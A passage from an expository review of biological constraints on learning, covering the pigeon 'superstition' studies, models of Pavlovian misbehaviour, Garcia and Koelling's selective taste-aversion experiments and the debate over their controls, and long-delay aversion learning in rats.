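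Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, re-examined the rituals Skinner had described. They fed pigeons every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds, regardless of what the birds did, and recorded the behaviour second by second. Early in each interval, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. Later, each bird settled into one activity, nearly always pecking at the wall around the food opening, and continued it until the food came. The overall pattern changed little when the birds had to peck a key for the food.

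One of their birds is a particular problem for Skinner's explanation. When food came at irregular times, this bird had its head in the food opening just before each delivery. Accidental reward should have strengthened that habit, since the bird was doing it as the grain arrived. But after the experimenters switched to regular 12-second intervals, the bird began pecking the wall before food instead, and it continued to do so for more than 90 further sessions.

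Staddon and Simmelhag thought substitution was not a fully satisfactory description of instinctive drift. They compared learning with natural selection. In their account, a situation that predicts food produces behaviour suited to food before any reward has strengthened it, and reward then eliminates the less effective behaviour. This explains why the pigs started rooting, but their persistence is harder to explain, because reward should have eliminated a habit that delayed every meal.

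### The Dayan model

A signal for reward or punishment can make a trained response more or less frequent. Skinner and William Estes found that rats almost stopped pressing a lever for food during a tone that ended in a shock, although pressing still earned just as much food. Estes later found that a tone that had preceded food made rats press more. A theory of misbehaviour therefore has to specify how strong the Pavlovian effect is and which response it favours.

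Dayan and colleagues wrote such a theory for the pigeon under an omission schedule. On each trial the simulated bird either withholds its peck and gets food, worth 1, or pecks and gets nothing. It learns three quantities: *q*N, the value of withholding; *q*G, the value of pecking; and *v*, the average reward it gets when the light comes on. It updates each estimate by moving it a fraction of the distance towards the reward it has just received. It updates *v* on every trial, but updates the value of an action only when it has taken that action.

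If only the learned values of the two actions mattered, the bird would soon withhold nearly every time. Dayan and colleagues add a pull towards pecking that grows with *v*, on the grounds that pigeons approach and peck at things that predict food. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pull counts against the learned values. The probability of withholding is then

*p* = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(*q*N − *q*G) − ω*v*])

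where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number μ sets how decisively the bird favours the better option.

Once the bird has learned the rule, *q*N = 1 and *q*G = 0. It eats on exactly those trials on which it withholds, so its average reward *v* equals *p*. With μ = 5, its behaviour settles where

*p* = σ(5[(1 − ω) − ω*p*])

| Weight on the Pavlovian pull, ω | Equation to solve | Share of trials on which the bird withholds and eats |
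|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* = σ(5) | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | *p* = σ(4 − *p*) | 0.95 |
| 2/3 | *p* = σ((5 − 10*p*)/3) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | *p* = σ(1 − 4*p*) | 0.38 |

The row for ω = 2/3 is easy to check, because *p* = 0.5 makes the expression in brackets zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. This holds for any μ. For ω = 0.8, *p* = 0.38 gives σ(−0.52) ≈ 0.37, so the solution lies just below 0.38.

Pecking limits itself because each peck loses the bird a meal, which lowers *v* and weakens the pull. The bird therefore never pecks on every trial, and each meal it earns strengthens the pull again. A more decisive bird would not do better at ω = 0.8. As μ grows, *p* falls towards (1 − ω)/ω, or 0.25, because a more decisive bird follows the stronger tendency more consistently, even when that tendency is harmful.

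The simulated bird pecks even though it has correctly learned that pecking brings no reward. In this model, misbehaviour is a failure to act on what the bird has learned, so further training on the consequences of pecking would not correct it; only a lower ω would. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high by default, because natural selection has acted on the tendency to approach signs of food for a very long time, but they think experience might adjust it.

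They present the model as an illustration and did not fit it to the records of individual birds. Because ω can take any value, the model can produce almost any amount of pecking. It does show that pecking can persist even when it reduces reward, and that a bonus for one action is enough to cause this if the bonus depends on how good the situation is.

### From pigeons to pigs

The equation describes a schedule in which pecking cancels the food, whereas the Brelands' pigs usually only delayed theirs. Burgos considers the omission reading of misbehaviour valid but not the only possible one. Whether the response cancels the food or only delays it matters a good deal. Suppose that rooting makes the food come later, so that a trip with rooting is worth 0.8 and a direct trip is worth 1. The average *v* is then 0.8 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is now the probability of going straight to the bank. At the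 modest weight of ω = 0.2, the equation becomes *p* = σ(−0.2*p*), and *p* settles at about 0.48.

With the same weight that made the pigeon lose one meal in twenty, the pig would root on more than half of its trips. The pig loses less by rooting than the pigeon does by pecking, and rooting hardly weakens the coin as a predictor of food, so the pull to root stays strong. In this model, the delay that troubled the Brelands is easier to explain than an outright loss of food would be.

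The model explains why a high-ω bird settles at a poor level of performance, but not why the pigs performed well for weeks and then got worse. The simulated bird starts by pecking on half of the trials, because it has learned nothing yet, then moves towards its settled level and stays there. With the learning rates that Dayan and colleagues used, this takes about a hundred trials. A high-ω bird never goes through a period of good performance first.

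Slower Pavlovian learning would produce a decline in withholding. If the bird learned the values of its actions quickly and *v* only gradually, then at ω = 0.8 it would at first withhold on up to 73 per cent of trials (σ(5 × 0.2) = 0.73), and this would fall towards 38 per cent as *v* grew. But this fits the animal evidence badly, because rats began gnawing a food-predicting ball within about five trials, and most pigeons pecked a food-predicting light within 40. Unless pigs are much slower, their coins should have become attractive in the first day or two.

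The other possibility is that ω rises with practice. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would take the pigeon from 95 per cent to 38 per cent. Dayan and colleagues suggest a reason for this, though they did not include it in the simulation. Early in training, an animal's control is goal-directed, meaning that it works out what its actions will lead to and chooses accordingly. With practice, habit takes over and the animal relies on stored values instead. An animal that foresees the lost meal may resist the Pavlovian pull more easily than one acting from habit, so misbehaviour should appear as the habit forms.

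This would account for the delay. Dayan and colleagues proposed testing it in rats, using brain lesions known to keep behaviour goal-directed or make it habitual, but had not done so. The growing number of coins per meal may also explain part of the decline. Until someone shows what makes ω rise, saying that it rises gradually only restates the pigs' decline in the model's terms.

### Interference in a small neural network

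Burgos simulated misbehaviour with three neural networks, each with a handful of units arranged in layers. One output unit stood for touching a token, the response that earned the reward. Another stood for the response that the reward triggers, such as chewing for food. The networks used the same learning rule and differed only in how these two units were connected. The chewing unit inhibited the touching unit when the reward was food, the licking unit excited the touching unit when it was water, and the two units had no connection when it was a sexual partner.

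Each network first received 100 pairings of its surroundings with the reward. It then had 20 chances to earn the reward by activating the touching unit to at least half its maximum. The food network earned three rewards, the water network 12 and the sexual-partner network all 20.

The food network's low score follows from the design, because Burgos wired the interference into the output layer by hand, as he acknowledges. His reasons for matching the wiring to the rewards are also weak. He treats licking as more compatible with touching because dehydration kills faster than starvation, and he concedes that a good rationale for the sexual-partner network is "elusive". The water network's result is less obvious. The connection meant to help the touching unit used up most of the limited strength available to that unit's inputs and left little for the connections carrying information about the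 surroundings, so the water network did worse than the one with no connection at all. The network with no connection also misbehaved most steadily of the three and lost nothing by it, so a strong Pavlovian response does harm only if something makes it compete with the rewarded one.

Like Dayan's, this simulation gets the timing wrong. All three networks misbehaved from the first operant trial, because the earlier pairings had already established the response. Those pairings took 90 to 100 trials to have an effect, compared with about five for Timberlake's rats. The few rewards that the food network earned came towards the end of training, whereas the pigs earned more at the start.

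Burgos's defence of general laws of learning still holds despite these problems. The same learning rule changed the connections in all three networks, but reward controlled the touching unit well in one and badly in another because their parts were connected differently.

### Pavlovian bias in people

In a go/no-go task, a person must act in response to some cues, usually by pressing a button, and hold still for others. Lesaint and colleagues report that Guitart-Masip and colleagues found many people have difficulty learning to hold still to win a reward. This resembles the pigeon's situation under an omission schedule, because the prospect of reward encourages action but the reward depends on doing nothing. It resembles the pigs' situation less closely, because the pigs had trouble maintaining a response they had already learned, whereas these people have trouble learning one.

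Lesaint and colleagues also used the human result in their pigeon theory. They had to decide whether an attractive light should favour only pecking, or also sitting beside it without pecking. They had it favour pecking alone, citing go/no-go studies as the reason. Their simulated pigeons' difficulty withholding pecks is therefore not independent evidence that people and pigeons share a mechanism.

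## Selective association: taste goes with illness, light and noise with shock

Equipotentiality covers signals as well as responses, and the best evidence against it for signals came out of research on radiation.

In the early 1950s John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation on rats at the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory. Domjan recounts that low doses had very little measurable effect, except that the rats drank less, and only in the radiation chamber. The water there came in plastic bottles. In their home cages the rats had glass bottles and drank normally. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a faint taste, which the rats had connected with feeling ill.

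Garcia tested the idea with Donald Kimeldorf, a radiation researcher, and Robert Koelling, then a hospital corpsman. They sweetened the water with saccharin and published the result in *Science* in 1955. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (1981), a lecture about his troubles with journals, Garcia recalled that three groups of rats drank sweet water during irradiation and three drank plain water. The rats that had drunk sweet water later avoided it, and they avoided it more after higher doses. The rats that had drunk plain water preferred saccharin more strongly after higher doses, because they had turned against plain water. Garcia wanted to point this out in the paper, but Kimeldorf thought reviewers would find the saccharin aversion hard enough to accept.

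*Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, in American Scientist, reports that a single pairing produced an aversion that lasted more than a month. Garcia also noticed that the rats seldom avoided the compartments where they had received the radiation. When they did, the avoidance took longer to develop and was less stable.

That suggests that a taste is a better signal for illness than a place is, but the comparison isn't fair, because a compartment surrounds the rat all the time while a taste arrives with the drink. Larsen and Hyde (1977), in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, point out that animals seldom learn to use a constant feature of their surroundings as a signal. A better test needed a sight and a sound that came and went with drinking, as a taste does.

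### Bright, noisy, tasty water

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) arranged for a rat's licking to switch on a light and a clicking noise. In most groups the water also had a distinctive taste, so each lick delivered the taste, the light and the clicks together. The four consequences, tested in groups of ten rats, were X-rays, lithium chloride (a salt that makes rats ill), an immediate electric shock and a delayed shock.

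After training, they tested the cues separately. In one test the rats could drink tasty water with no light or clicks, and in another they could drink plain water that set off the light and clicks. The rats that had been ill avoided the tasty water but not the bright, noisy water. The rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

In the X-ray study, unlike the others, one group received only the taste and another only the light and clicks. The result was the same as with lithium.

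Garcia and Koelling included the delayed shock because illness begins some time after a drink, while a shock can be immediate. The delayed shock made the rats avoid the light and clicks, just as the immediate shock did. If tastes were simply easier to associate with any delayed consequence, the rats should have avoided the taste instead.

Garcia and Koelling concluded that the consequence determines which cue an animal learns about. *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski's history of Garcia's work, quotes their suggestion that natural selection might have favoured a link between taste or smell and internal discomfort, since these senses sample what is about to enter the body.

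### Why the crossover matters

If Garcia and Koelling had used only illness, the rats would have avoided the taste and ignored the light and noise, and a critic could have said that the taste was simply easier to notice. If they had tested only the taste, with both illness and shock, the critic could have said that illness was the harsher punishment. The full experiment rules out both explanations, because the rats avoided the taste after illness but the light and noise after shock.

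To see why, suppose that each cue has a strength *a*, each consequence has a strength *b*, and the amount a rat learns is *a* × *b*. The illness groups learned more about the taste:

*a*(taste) × *b*(illness) > *a*(light) × *b*(illness)

Dividing both sides by *b*(illness) gives *a*(taste) > *a*(light). But the shock groups learned more about the light, so dividing by *b*(shock) gives *a*(light) > *a*(taste), which contradicts the first result. The same contradiction follows from any rule, product or not, under which a stronger cue always produces more learning.

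Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. Rats learned nothing about the taste from shock, but they could learn about the taste from illness and about the light from shock. Those are the two checks needed to establish a failure of association. Domjan knows of no earlier study of a biological constraint, by the Brelands or anyone else, with a convincing double dissociation.

He adds that the result shows as much about light, noise and shock as it does about taste and illness, although people usually remember only the part about taste and illness. A rat shocked while drinking does not associate the shock with the taste, even though the taste was in its mouth at the time.

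Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food in 1968, using pellet size and taste as the two cues. Shock made hungry rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste. Domjan considers this version less well controlled, because a rat has to act to taste a pellet but can see its size without doing anything. He doubts the difference mattered much, since he and Wilson later obtained the same effect when the experimenter delivered both kinds of cue.

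### When cues compete

When two cues occur together, an animal often learns about the stronger one and little about the weaker. This is called overshadowing. Larsen and Hyde raised it as an objection to experiments that combined taste, light and sound. Perhaps a rat can connect a click with illness, but doesn't do so when a taste is also present.

The X-ray study partly answers this, because its audiovisual group had no added taste to compete with the light and clicks. Domjan and Wilson (1972) gave each rat only one cue, either saccharin in the water or a tone while the water flowed. The rats still associated the taste with illness more readily than the tone.

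Larsen and Hyde tried to make it as easy as possible for rats to associate a sound with illness. They trained 24 rats over 20 daily sessions and made each rat ill on half of the days with apomorphine, the drug Podkopaev had given his dog. For some rats, the water had a different taste on the days they would be made ill. For the others, the taste was the same every day, but on those days they heard rapid clicking whenever they touched the drinking tube. The rats that could use taste quickly learned to stop drinking on the dangerous days. The rats that had only the clicks to go by drank as much on dangerous days as on safe ones, whether the injection came two minutes into the session or 45 minutes after it. Larsen and Hyde did not rule out that more training might eventually have worked, but they saw no sign of learning in these rats after ten illnesses.

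A taste can even help an animal learn about another cue. Garcia describes an experiment in which hawks that became ill after eating black mice then refused both black and white mice. But when the black mouse had also tasted different, the hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight and still ate white ones. Pigeons learned little about blue water as a warning of illness, but after drinking water that was both blue and salty, they strongly avoided blue water without the salt. Overshadowing predicts that the taste would instead weaken learning about the color. These results also show that a sight can become a warning of illness under the right conditions, at least in animals that find their food by eye.

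Animals seem to associate tastes with illness because they feel it inside the body, rather than because it builds up more slowly and lasts longer than shock. Garcia reports that several researchers varied the place, timing and intensity of shocks to imitate illness, and that the selective effect did not change. Bowman (1976) instead tested a brief internal disturbance by inflating a balloon inside a rat's stomach, which starts within seconds and is over in minutes. Rats still came to avoid the flavour they had drunk with it. The disturbance need not involve poison. *Conditioned taste aversions* (Lin, Arthurs and Reilly, 2016) lists motion sickness, strong magnetic fields, running and swimming among the events that can turn an animal against a taste.

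### The missing control groups

By Garcia's account, several journals rejected his 1966 paper with Koelling. Gradowski names *Science* and the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* among them. Garcia recalled that some reviewers said the paper had too many treatments and others too few. One objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment, and Garcia implied that the same was true of shock. The paper came out in *Psychonomic Science*, which had much less prestige. *Science* then promptly accepted the 1968 version with the pellets.

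Some of the resistance was reasonable, though. Every group in the 1966 experiment received its cue and punishment together, so the experiment had no control group that received them unpaired. M. E. Bitterman, a prominent learning theorist, pressed this point in *Science* in 1975 and 1976. A rat that has recently been ill might avoid saccharin even if it never drank any before the illness, and a rat that has recently been shocked might avoid a buzzer it has never heard. Psychologists call this pseudoconditioning, because it looks like learning about a pairing but does not depend on one.

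Garcia answered that the 1955 study had included rats that became ill after drinking plain water, and that these rats did not avoid saccharin. This is a good reply for taste and illness, but not for the other three combinations. Domjan and Wilson had also included control groups injected with harmless salt water. Domjan thought at the time that these controls should have satisfied Bitterman, but he later changed his mind because rats that have never been ill cannot show what illness does by itself.

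Domjan credits Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland with the version of the objection that convinced him. They suggested in 1976 that shock might make a rat more alert to sights and sounds in general, and that illness might make it more alert to tastes. This would produce a crossover without the rat connecting any cue with any consequence. The algebra above does not exclude this possibility, because the strength of a cue would change with the punishment.

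Van Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that this does happen. They let rats get used to a spout that set off either a light or a noise, then shocked the rats and offered them two spouts, one for each cue. The rats avoided whichever cue was new to them, although neither had ever come before a shock. In another experiment, rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier drank less of a new saccharin solution. When Miller and Domjan tested both treatments with both kinds of cue, shock made rats wary only of lights and noises, and lithium made them wary only of a taste.

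The wariness after shock was gone within five minutes, and the wariness after lithium within six hours. Both effects could still have influenced the earlier experiments, which all used several training trials, because a punishment on one trial might affect what the rat noticed on the next.

To rule this out, Miller and Domjan gave rats a single training trial and exposed every trained rat to both punishments, lithium and shock. A rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received one of the punishments. The next day it received the other, with no cue. After three days in the apparatus without punishment, it could choose between the spout with its cue and a spout with plain water.

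| Cue on day 1 | Punishment after the cue | Punishment on day 2 | Choice on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lithium | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Shock | Lithium | Almost complete avoidance of the light |
| Saccharin | Lithium | Shock | Almost complete avoidance of saccharin |
| Saccharin | Shock | Lithium | No sign of learning |

Two further groups had harmless injections on both days, to show how much rats drink when neither cue has come before anything bad.

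The two groups that received a shock on the first day and lithium on the second had identical histories of punishment, but the rats that had seen the light avoided it, while the rats that had tasted saccharin did not avoid saccharin. Sensitisation cannot explain this difference, particularly since the test came four days after the last punishment. Miller and Domjan obtained the result in three experiments of this kind, and Miller obtained it in two more.

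Garcia told his audience that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning". He saw the short-lived wariness as more evidence for his view, since it was also selective. He was right about the main result, but his critics had identified a real effect that his experiment could not have distinguished from learning.

### Learned but not shown

A rat might connect a click with illness and feel queasy when it hears the click, but drink anyway. Most of the rat experiments would have missed this because they measured only drinking, whereas Podkopaev watched his dog for signs of nausea.

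In 1984, Miller looked for signs of learning other than drinking. He delivered saccharin straight into the rat's mouth through a tube and played a noise regardless of what the rat was doing, so neither cue depended on a spout. When they heard the noise, rats reared up less and froze only if they had been trained with shock. When they tasted saccharin, rats gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads only if they had been trained with illness. In another experiment, he removed the spout and recorded how long each rat spent near where it had been. The same selective pattern appeared, so it does not depend on measuring learning by drinking.

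Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984), in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, tested whether rats had learned to associate a tone with illness but could not retrieve the memory. They paired a tone with lithium once, then gave some rats a reminder, such as the tone again or another dose of lithium in a different place. Such reminders can bring back other kinds of learning that seem to have failed. In the first of six experiments, the rats drank an average of 14 to 17 millilitres of sugar solution in a test with the tone, whether or not they had received a reminder. Rats that had tasted the sugar before their lithium drank about one millilitre. None of the six experiments found evidence of a hidden memory of the tone's pairing with lithium.

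Schachtman and colleagues cite several experiments in which rats did connect a sound with illness. These experiments used indirect methods, such as testing whether the supposedly useless cue interfered with learning about another one. Schachtman and colleagues suggest that these methods detect weak associations that an ordinary drinking test misses. They also note that repeated pairings usually produce some learning, which agrees with the results of Podkopaev and Krylov, who needed repeated injections.

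Garcia says that rats can also learn to use a flavour to avoid shock, though they rely more on its smell than its taste. But a flavour paired with illness seems to become disgusting to the rat, which gapes and rubs its chin on the floor, while a flavour paired with shock seems to become only a sign of danger. In a later recollection in *Conditioned Taste Aversions* (2005), Garcia adds that rats punished with foot pain for drinking something sweet do not go on to avoid sweetness in other places, while a single bout of nausea gives them a general distaste for it.

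The evidence counts far more against the claim that animals learn all associations equally easily than against Kimble's weaker claim that they can learn any association. Repeatedly pairing a sound with illness may still produce some learning.

### Newborn rats

In 1974 the psychologist T. J. Testa argued that rats might acquire their bias from experience. An adult rat has eaten hundreds of meals, and each time a taste has come before a feeling in its gut, while knocks and scratches have usually come with things it could see, hear or feel. If Testa was right, ordinary learning would explain selective association, and evolution would not have had to build it in.

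Domjan and his colleagues thought it would be too difficult to raise rats without exposing them to these regularities, so they tested rats that had little experience of them. Gemberling, Domjan and Amsel (1980), in *Aversion learning in 5-day-old rats*, used pups whose eyes and ears had not yet opened, so they replaced lights and clicks with the feel of smooth cardboard under the pup. For the taste, they infused saccharin into the pup's mouth. They measured how much saccharin a pup later swallowed, and how long it stayed on cardboard when it could move to terrycloth.

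The pups given lithium avoided saccharin but not cardboard, while those given shock avoided only cardboard. Gail Gemberling and Domjan then found a similar pattern in one-day-old pups. At that age, pups associated taste with illness only if the injection came immediately after the taste, so the bias does not depend on the ability to learn across long delays, which appears later.

These results make Testa's explanation unlikely, though a defender could still appeal to experience in the womb. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible. However, the experiments do not show that newborn rats would favour light and noise as signals for shock, because the pups' external cue was a texture. In the five-day-old pups, lithium produced an aversion only in a concentrated solution, which irritates the tissues. Gemberling and colleagues concluded that this irritation contributed to the aversion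 along with the drug. Pain inside the body therefore apparently helped the pups learn to avoid a taste, although pain in the skin did not.

### Lights, tones and food

These experiments all used punishment, but selective association also occurs with reward, as Weiss and Panlilio (2015) describe in *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning*. In 1973 Foree and LoLordo trained pigeons to press a pedal whenever a red light and a tone came on together. For some birds pressing earned grain, and for others it prevented a shock. When the light and tone later came on separately, the birds trained with grain responded mostly to the light, while those trained with shock responded more to the tone. Schindler and Weiss found the same pattern in rats, including in an experiment with the kind of controls Rescorla and Holland had recommended.

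Weiss and Panlilio doubt that the food and the shock themselves produce this difference. They argue that light has more control over behaviour when a situation is better than the alternative, and sound has more when it is worse. In one comparison, two groups of animals avoided shock on the same schedule while a light and tone were on, but had different conditions while they were off. The tone controlled the animals' behaviour if the period with the light and tone was worse than the period without them, and the light did if it was better. The experimenters could also overcome the bias by training the animals with the weaker cue first.

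This account explains the results with lights and tones well, but not Garcia and Koelling's result. Illness and shock are both unpleasant, so under a rule based on whether a situation is good or bad, the rats would avoid the same cue after either one. The experiments with pigeons and rats that worked for food still show that a cue's usefulness can depend on the consequence even without poison, and that prior training can overcome some of these biases.

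### A small literature

Researchers have published about three thousand reports on learned taste aversions. Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen papers test both taste and an external cue with both illness and shock, as Garcia and Koelling did. Garcia's group published two of these and Domjan's published five. Larsen and Hyde's experiment would not count because it had no shock groups, nor would the many studies that only pair a taste with illness.

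The result has therefore been tested less independently than its place in textbooks suggests, and most of the careful control experiments come from a single laboratory. The effects in those experiments were large, however, and appeared with several measures of learning and at very different ages. Domjan thinks the full design is rare because nobody who started from the natural life of rats would think of it. Rats avoid poison as part of finding food and avoid pain as part of escaping predators, and biologists study these behaviors separately. Garcia and Koelling put them in one experiment because they wanted to know whether the laws of learning were general.

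## Learning from one illness hours after the meal

Food poisoning takes time to cause illness, and in every other kind of conditioning a fairly short delay between signal and consequence prevents learning. Thorndike expected that his cat would never connect a button with a door that opened 500 seconds later, and laboratory results suggested a much lower limit. Andrews (1973), in *The combined effects of dosage level and CS-UCS interval*, cites experiments from the 1950s in which rats went on pressing a lever for food that came five or ten seconds late. The rats that kept pressing tended to face the lever while they waited, which may have helped them connect the press with the food. In *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed* (Costa and Boakes, 2007), rats whose food was delayed by 20 seconds from the start of training never pressed much. Rats that first learned with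 immediate food continued to press after the same delay was introduced, so the delay interfered more with learning the response than with maintaining it.

Pavlovian learning has a similar limit. According to Kwok and Boakes (2015) in *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, animals typically form no association between two events more than a minute apart. More happens during a longer gap, so it is harder to work out which event mattered. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

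### From minutes to hours

Garcia, Ervin and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweet water and injected them with apomorphine after various delays. Garcia later said that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the rats' aversion to the water, and rats still learned when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink. Two journals rejected the paper. Garcia's group then tested whether rats also learn from a delayed benefit. They gave water sweetened with saccharin to rats deficient in thiamine, a vitamin, and injected them with thiamine afterwards. These rats came to drink more saccharin, and a 30-minute delay again made little difference.

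James Smith and David Roll (1967) tested how long after a drink rats could be made ill and still learn to avoid its taste. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes the design. Thirsty rats drank saccharin for the first time and received a dose of X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. They could then choose between saccharin and water for two days. They drank less saccharin than rats given a sham exposure, even after the 12-hour delay, though the 12-hour result was only marginally significant. With sucrose, the longest delay that still produced an aversion was 6 hours.

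Andrews varied the strength of the illness as well as the delay. She gave 160 rats one drink of saccharin and later put salt water into their stomachs through a tube, at one of four concentrations and after one of five delays. The weakest concentration matched the body's own fluids and served as the control. Aversions were about equally strong after delays of half an hour, an hour and a half, and four and a half hours, but she found none after 13.5 or 24 hours. Saltier water produced stronger and more lasting aversions but did not extend the delay over which rats could learn. She used only eight rats for each combination, so she could have missed a weak aversion, and she tested no delays between 4.5 and 13.5 hours. Her results are compatible with Smith and Roll's.

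### Three properties that come apart

Rats in these experiments learned about a taste, from a single illness, and over a long delay. Each of these three features of learning can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one ability.

One-trial learning is the least unusual feature of taste aversion. Miller and Domjan's rats avoided a light after a single shock. The number of trials may also be a poor measure of how easily an association forms. *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Nature Neuroscience suggesting that learning about a signal for reward depends on the time between rewards, not the number of pairings. If that also holds for illness, a single poisoning may have such a strong effect partly because animals are rarely ill.

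Rats can learn selectively without being able to learn across a delay. The one-day-old pups linked taste with illness only when the injection came at once, and older rats show the same pattern with smell. In an experiment by Claire Palmerino that Garcia describes, rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed immediately, but not if it came 30 minutes later. When a taste had accompanied the odour, rats later avoided the odour on its own, and even a two-hour delay did not weaken this aversion.

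The best evidence for long-delay learning without illness is much weaker. In 1973 Lett put rats in a T-shaped maze once a day, returned them to their home cages, and fed them in the maze the next day only if they had chosen the correct arm the day before. The rats appeared to learn, but Kwok and Boakes note that other researchers have long challenged the reliability of her data.

### Does the taste linger?

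The rat may still be tasting the saccharin when the nausea begins, because a trace could stay in the mouth or come back up from the stomach. The taste and the illness would then not really be separated by hours. Bitterman, who had pressed Garcia about control groups, suggested an explanation of this kind.

Several facts count against the idea that rats still taste the food, or taste it again, when they fall ill. Rats cannot vomit, so the food does not come back into the mouth. Six hours after drinking sucrose, a rat has digested it, leaving only a slight rise in blood sugar. Kwok and Boakes consider a 1970 experiment by Nachman the most compelling evidence. In that experiment, rats learned to avoid water of a particular temperature when illness followed after a delay, although the water must have reached body temperature soon after they swallowed it.

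Lingering tastes might still help a little. The gut has taste receptors much like those on the tongue, and experiments described in American Scientist show that rats can associate a taste in the intestine with illness. But Nachman's rats had no such cue.

A taste seems to stay available for hours to be associated with illness, but not with every other event. Experimenters can test this by giving a rat two tastes in succession, making the second aversive, and checking whether the rat now avoids the first. It does so only if the two tastes came within a few seconds of each other. This counts against a related idea, that the brain holds on to tastes for an unusually long time, because the rat should then also be able to connect two tastes given hours apart.

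### Competition for the blame

Sam Revusky proposed in 1971 that a long delay prevents learning only because other events during the delay compete for association with the consequence. Before a shock, a rat sees and hears many things that it can readily associate with the shock. But it usually tastes very little between a meal and the illness that follows, and sights and sounds compete only weakly. If he is right, rats can learn from illness after a long delay because they associate it more readily with tastes than with sights or sounds.

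The theory predicts that a second taste during the delay will interfere with learning about the first. Revusky gave rats saccharin, then vinegar 15 minutes later, and made them ill an hour after that. They learned less about the saccharin than rats that drank water instead of vinegar, and stronger vinegar interfered more.

In several similar experiments, Kwok and Boakes gave rats sucrose, injected them with lithium 65 minutes later, and gave them a sour drink of dilute hydrochloric acid in the interval. The acid interfered more with the sucrose aversion if the rats drank it in the same place as the sucrose, if they had not tasted it before, and if it came late in the interval. Even putting the rats in an unfamiliar place weakened the aversion, provided it happened just before the injection.

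These effects are awkward for standard theories of competition, in which rats need more than one trial before one cue weakens learning about another. Kwok and Boakes suggest that an illness comes in bouts, so that a single injection acts like several trials. They combine this with a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. At each bout, the link between a taste and nausea grows by

*a* × (1 − *V*)

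where *a* is how readily the rat connects that taste with nausea, and *V* is how strongly everything it has tasted already predicts nausea. Suppose *a* is 0.3 for sucrose. Acid drunk early in the interval also has a value of 0.3, and acid drunk just before the injection has 0.5, because less has happened since. These numbers are only an illustration.

| What the rat drank | Sucrose link after first bout | *V* after first bout | Sucrose link after second bout |
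|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Sucrose, then acid early in the interval | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Sucrose, then acid late in the interval | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The acid had no effect on the response to sucrose after one bout of illness. It did after two bouts, and acid given late had a larger effect than acid given early.

Competition clearly happens, but it may not explain why learning fades with delay. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, object that the aversion weakens with delay even when rats taste nothing in between. They had also found that three new, strong-tasting solutions interfered relatively little. Kwok and Boakes reply that rats usually have their ordinary food during the delay, and that sights or smells may remind them of other foods. They had some evidence for reminders, since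 an almond flavour that rats had twice drunk together with acid interfered more than almond they had drunk separately. But after six such pairings the effect reversed. Nobody had yet shown that everyday distractions are strong enough to produce the whole decline.

The newborn pups are also hard to explain with Revusky's theory. They had presumably tasted little besides milk, so by that theory they should have learned despite a delay. Since they didn't, learning over a delay must also depend on something that matures later.

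### Learning that a food is safe

Kalat and Rozin thought that rats fail to learn an aversion after a long delay because by then they have learned that the food is safe. A rat treats a new food as possibly dangerous at first, but gradually reclassifies it as safe as the hours pass without illness, so a later illness has less effect.

This would also explain why familiar foods are harder to condition. In one of their experiments, some rats drank a protein solution once, three weeks before they drank it again and were poisoned. They learned a weaker aversion than rats that had never tasted the solution before, and the single early drink reduced the aversion about as much as a drink the day before. In other experiments, one earlier drink reduced it about as much as three or seven. A rat that remembers a drink for three weeks has evidently not forgotten it after six hours, so simple forgetting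 cannot explain the effect of delay.

In the main test, some rats drank the same solution twice, four hours and again half an hour before poisoning. If delay weakens the aversion because the memory of the taste fades, the second drink should refresh that memory, and these rats should learn as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before. If delay weakens it because the rats learn that the solution is safe, their aversion should be weaker. It was weaker in all four versions of the experiment, and about as weak as in rats that drank only at the earlier time.

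That is strong evidence that a taste starts to become familiar within hours. It does not show that this process accounts for all of the decline with delay, since an extra drink might weaken learning in some other way. The animal may also learn something less specific than that the taste is "safe". Lights and sounds that have led to nothing also become harder to associate with shock, an effect known as latent inhibition, and the animal seems to learn only that they predict nothing. Kalat and Rozin conceded that the same might be true of tastes.

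Familiarity protects only partly against aversion. Garcia lists aversions to familiar drinks in rats, familiar prey in coyotes and hawks, and familiar foods in children. The protection can also wear off. Kwok and Boakes let rats drink acid on two days and found that ten days later the acid interfered with learning about sucrose as much as if it were new. This is hard to reconcile with Kalat and Rozin's three-week result, although the two experiments measured familiarity differently.

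### How the brain bridges the gap

Kwok and Boakes speculated that nausea activates memories of recent food more strongly than other memories, especially if the food was new. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues found something very similar in mice (*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, 2025).

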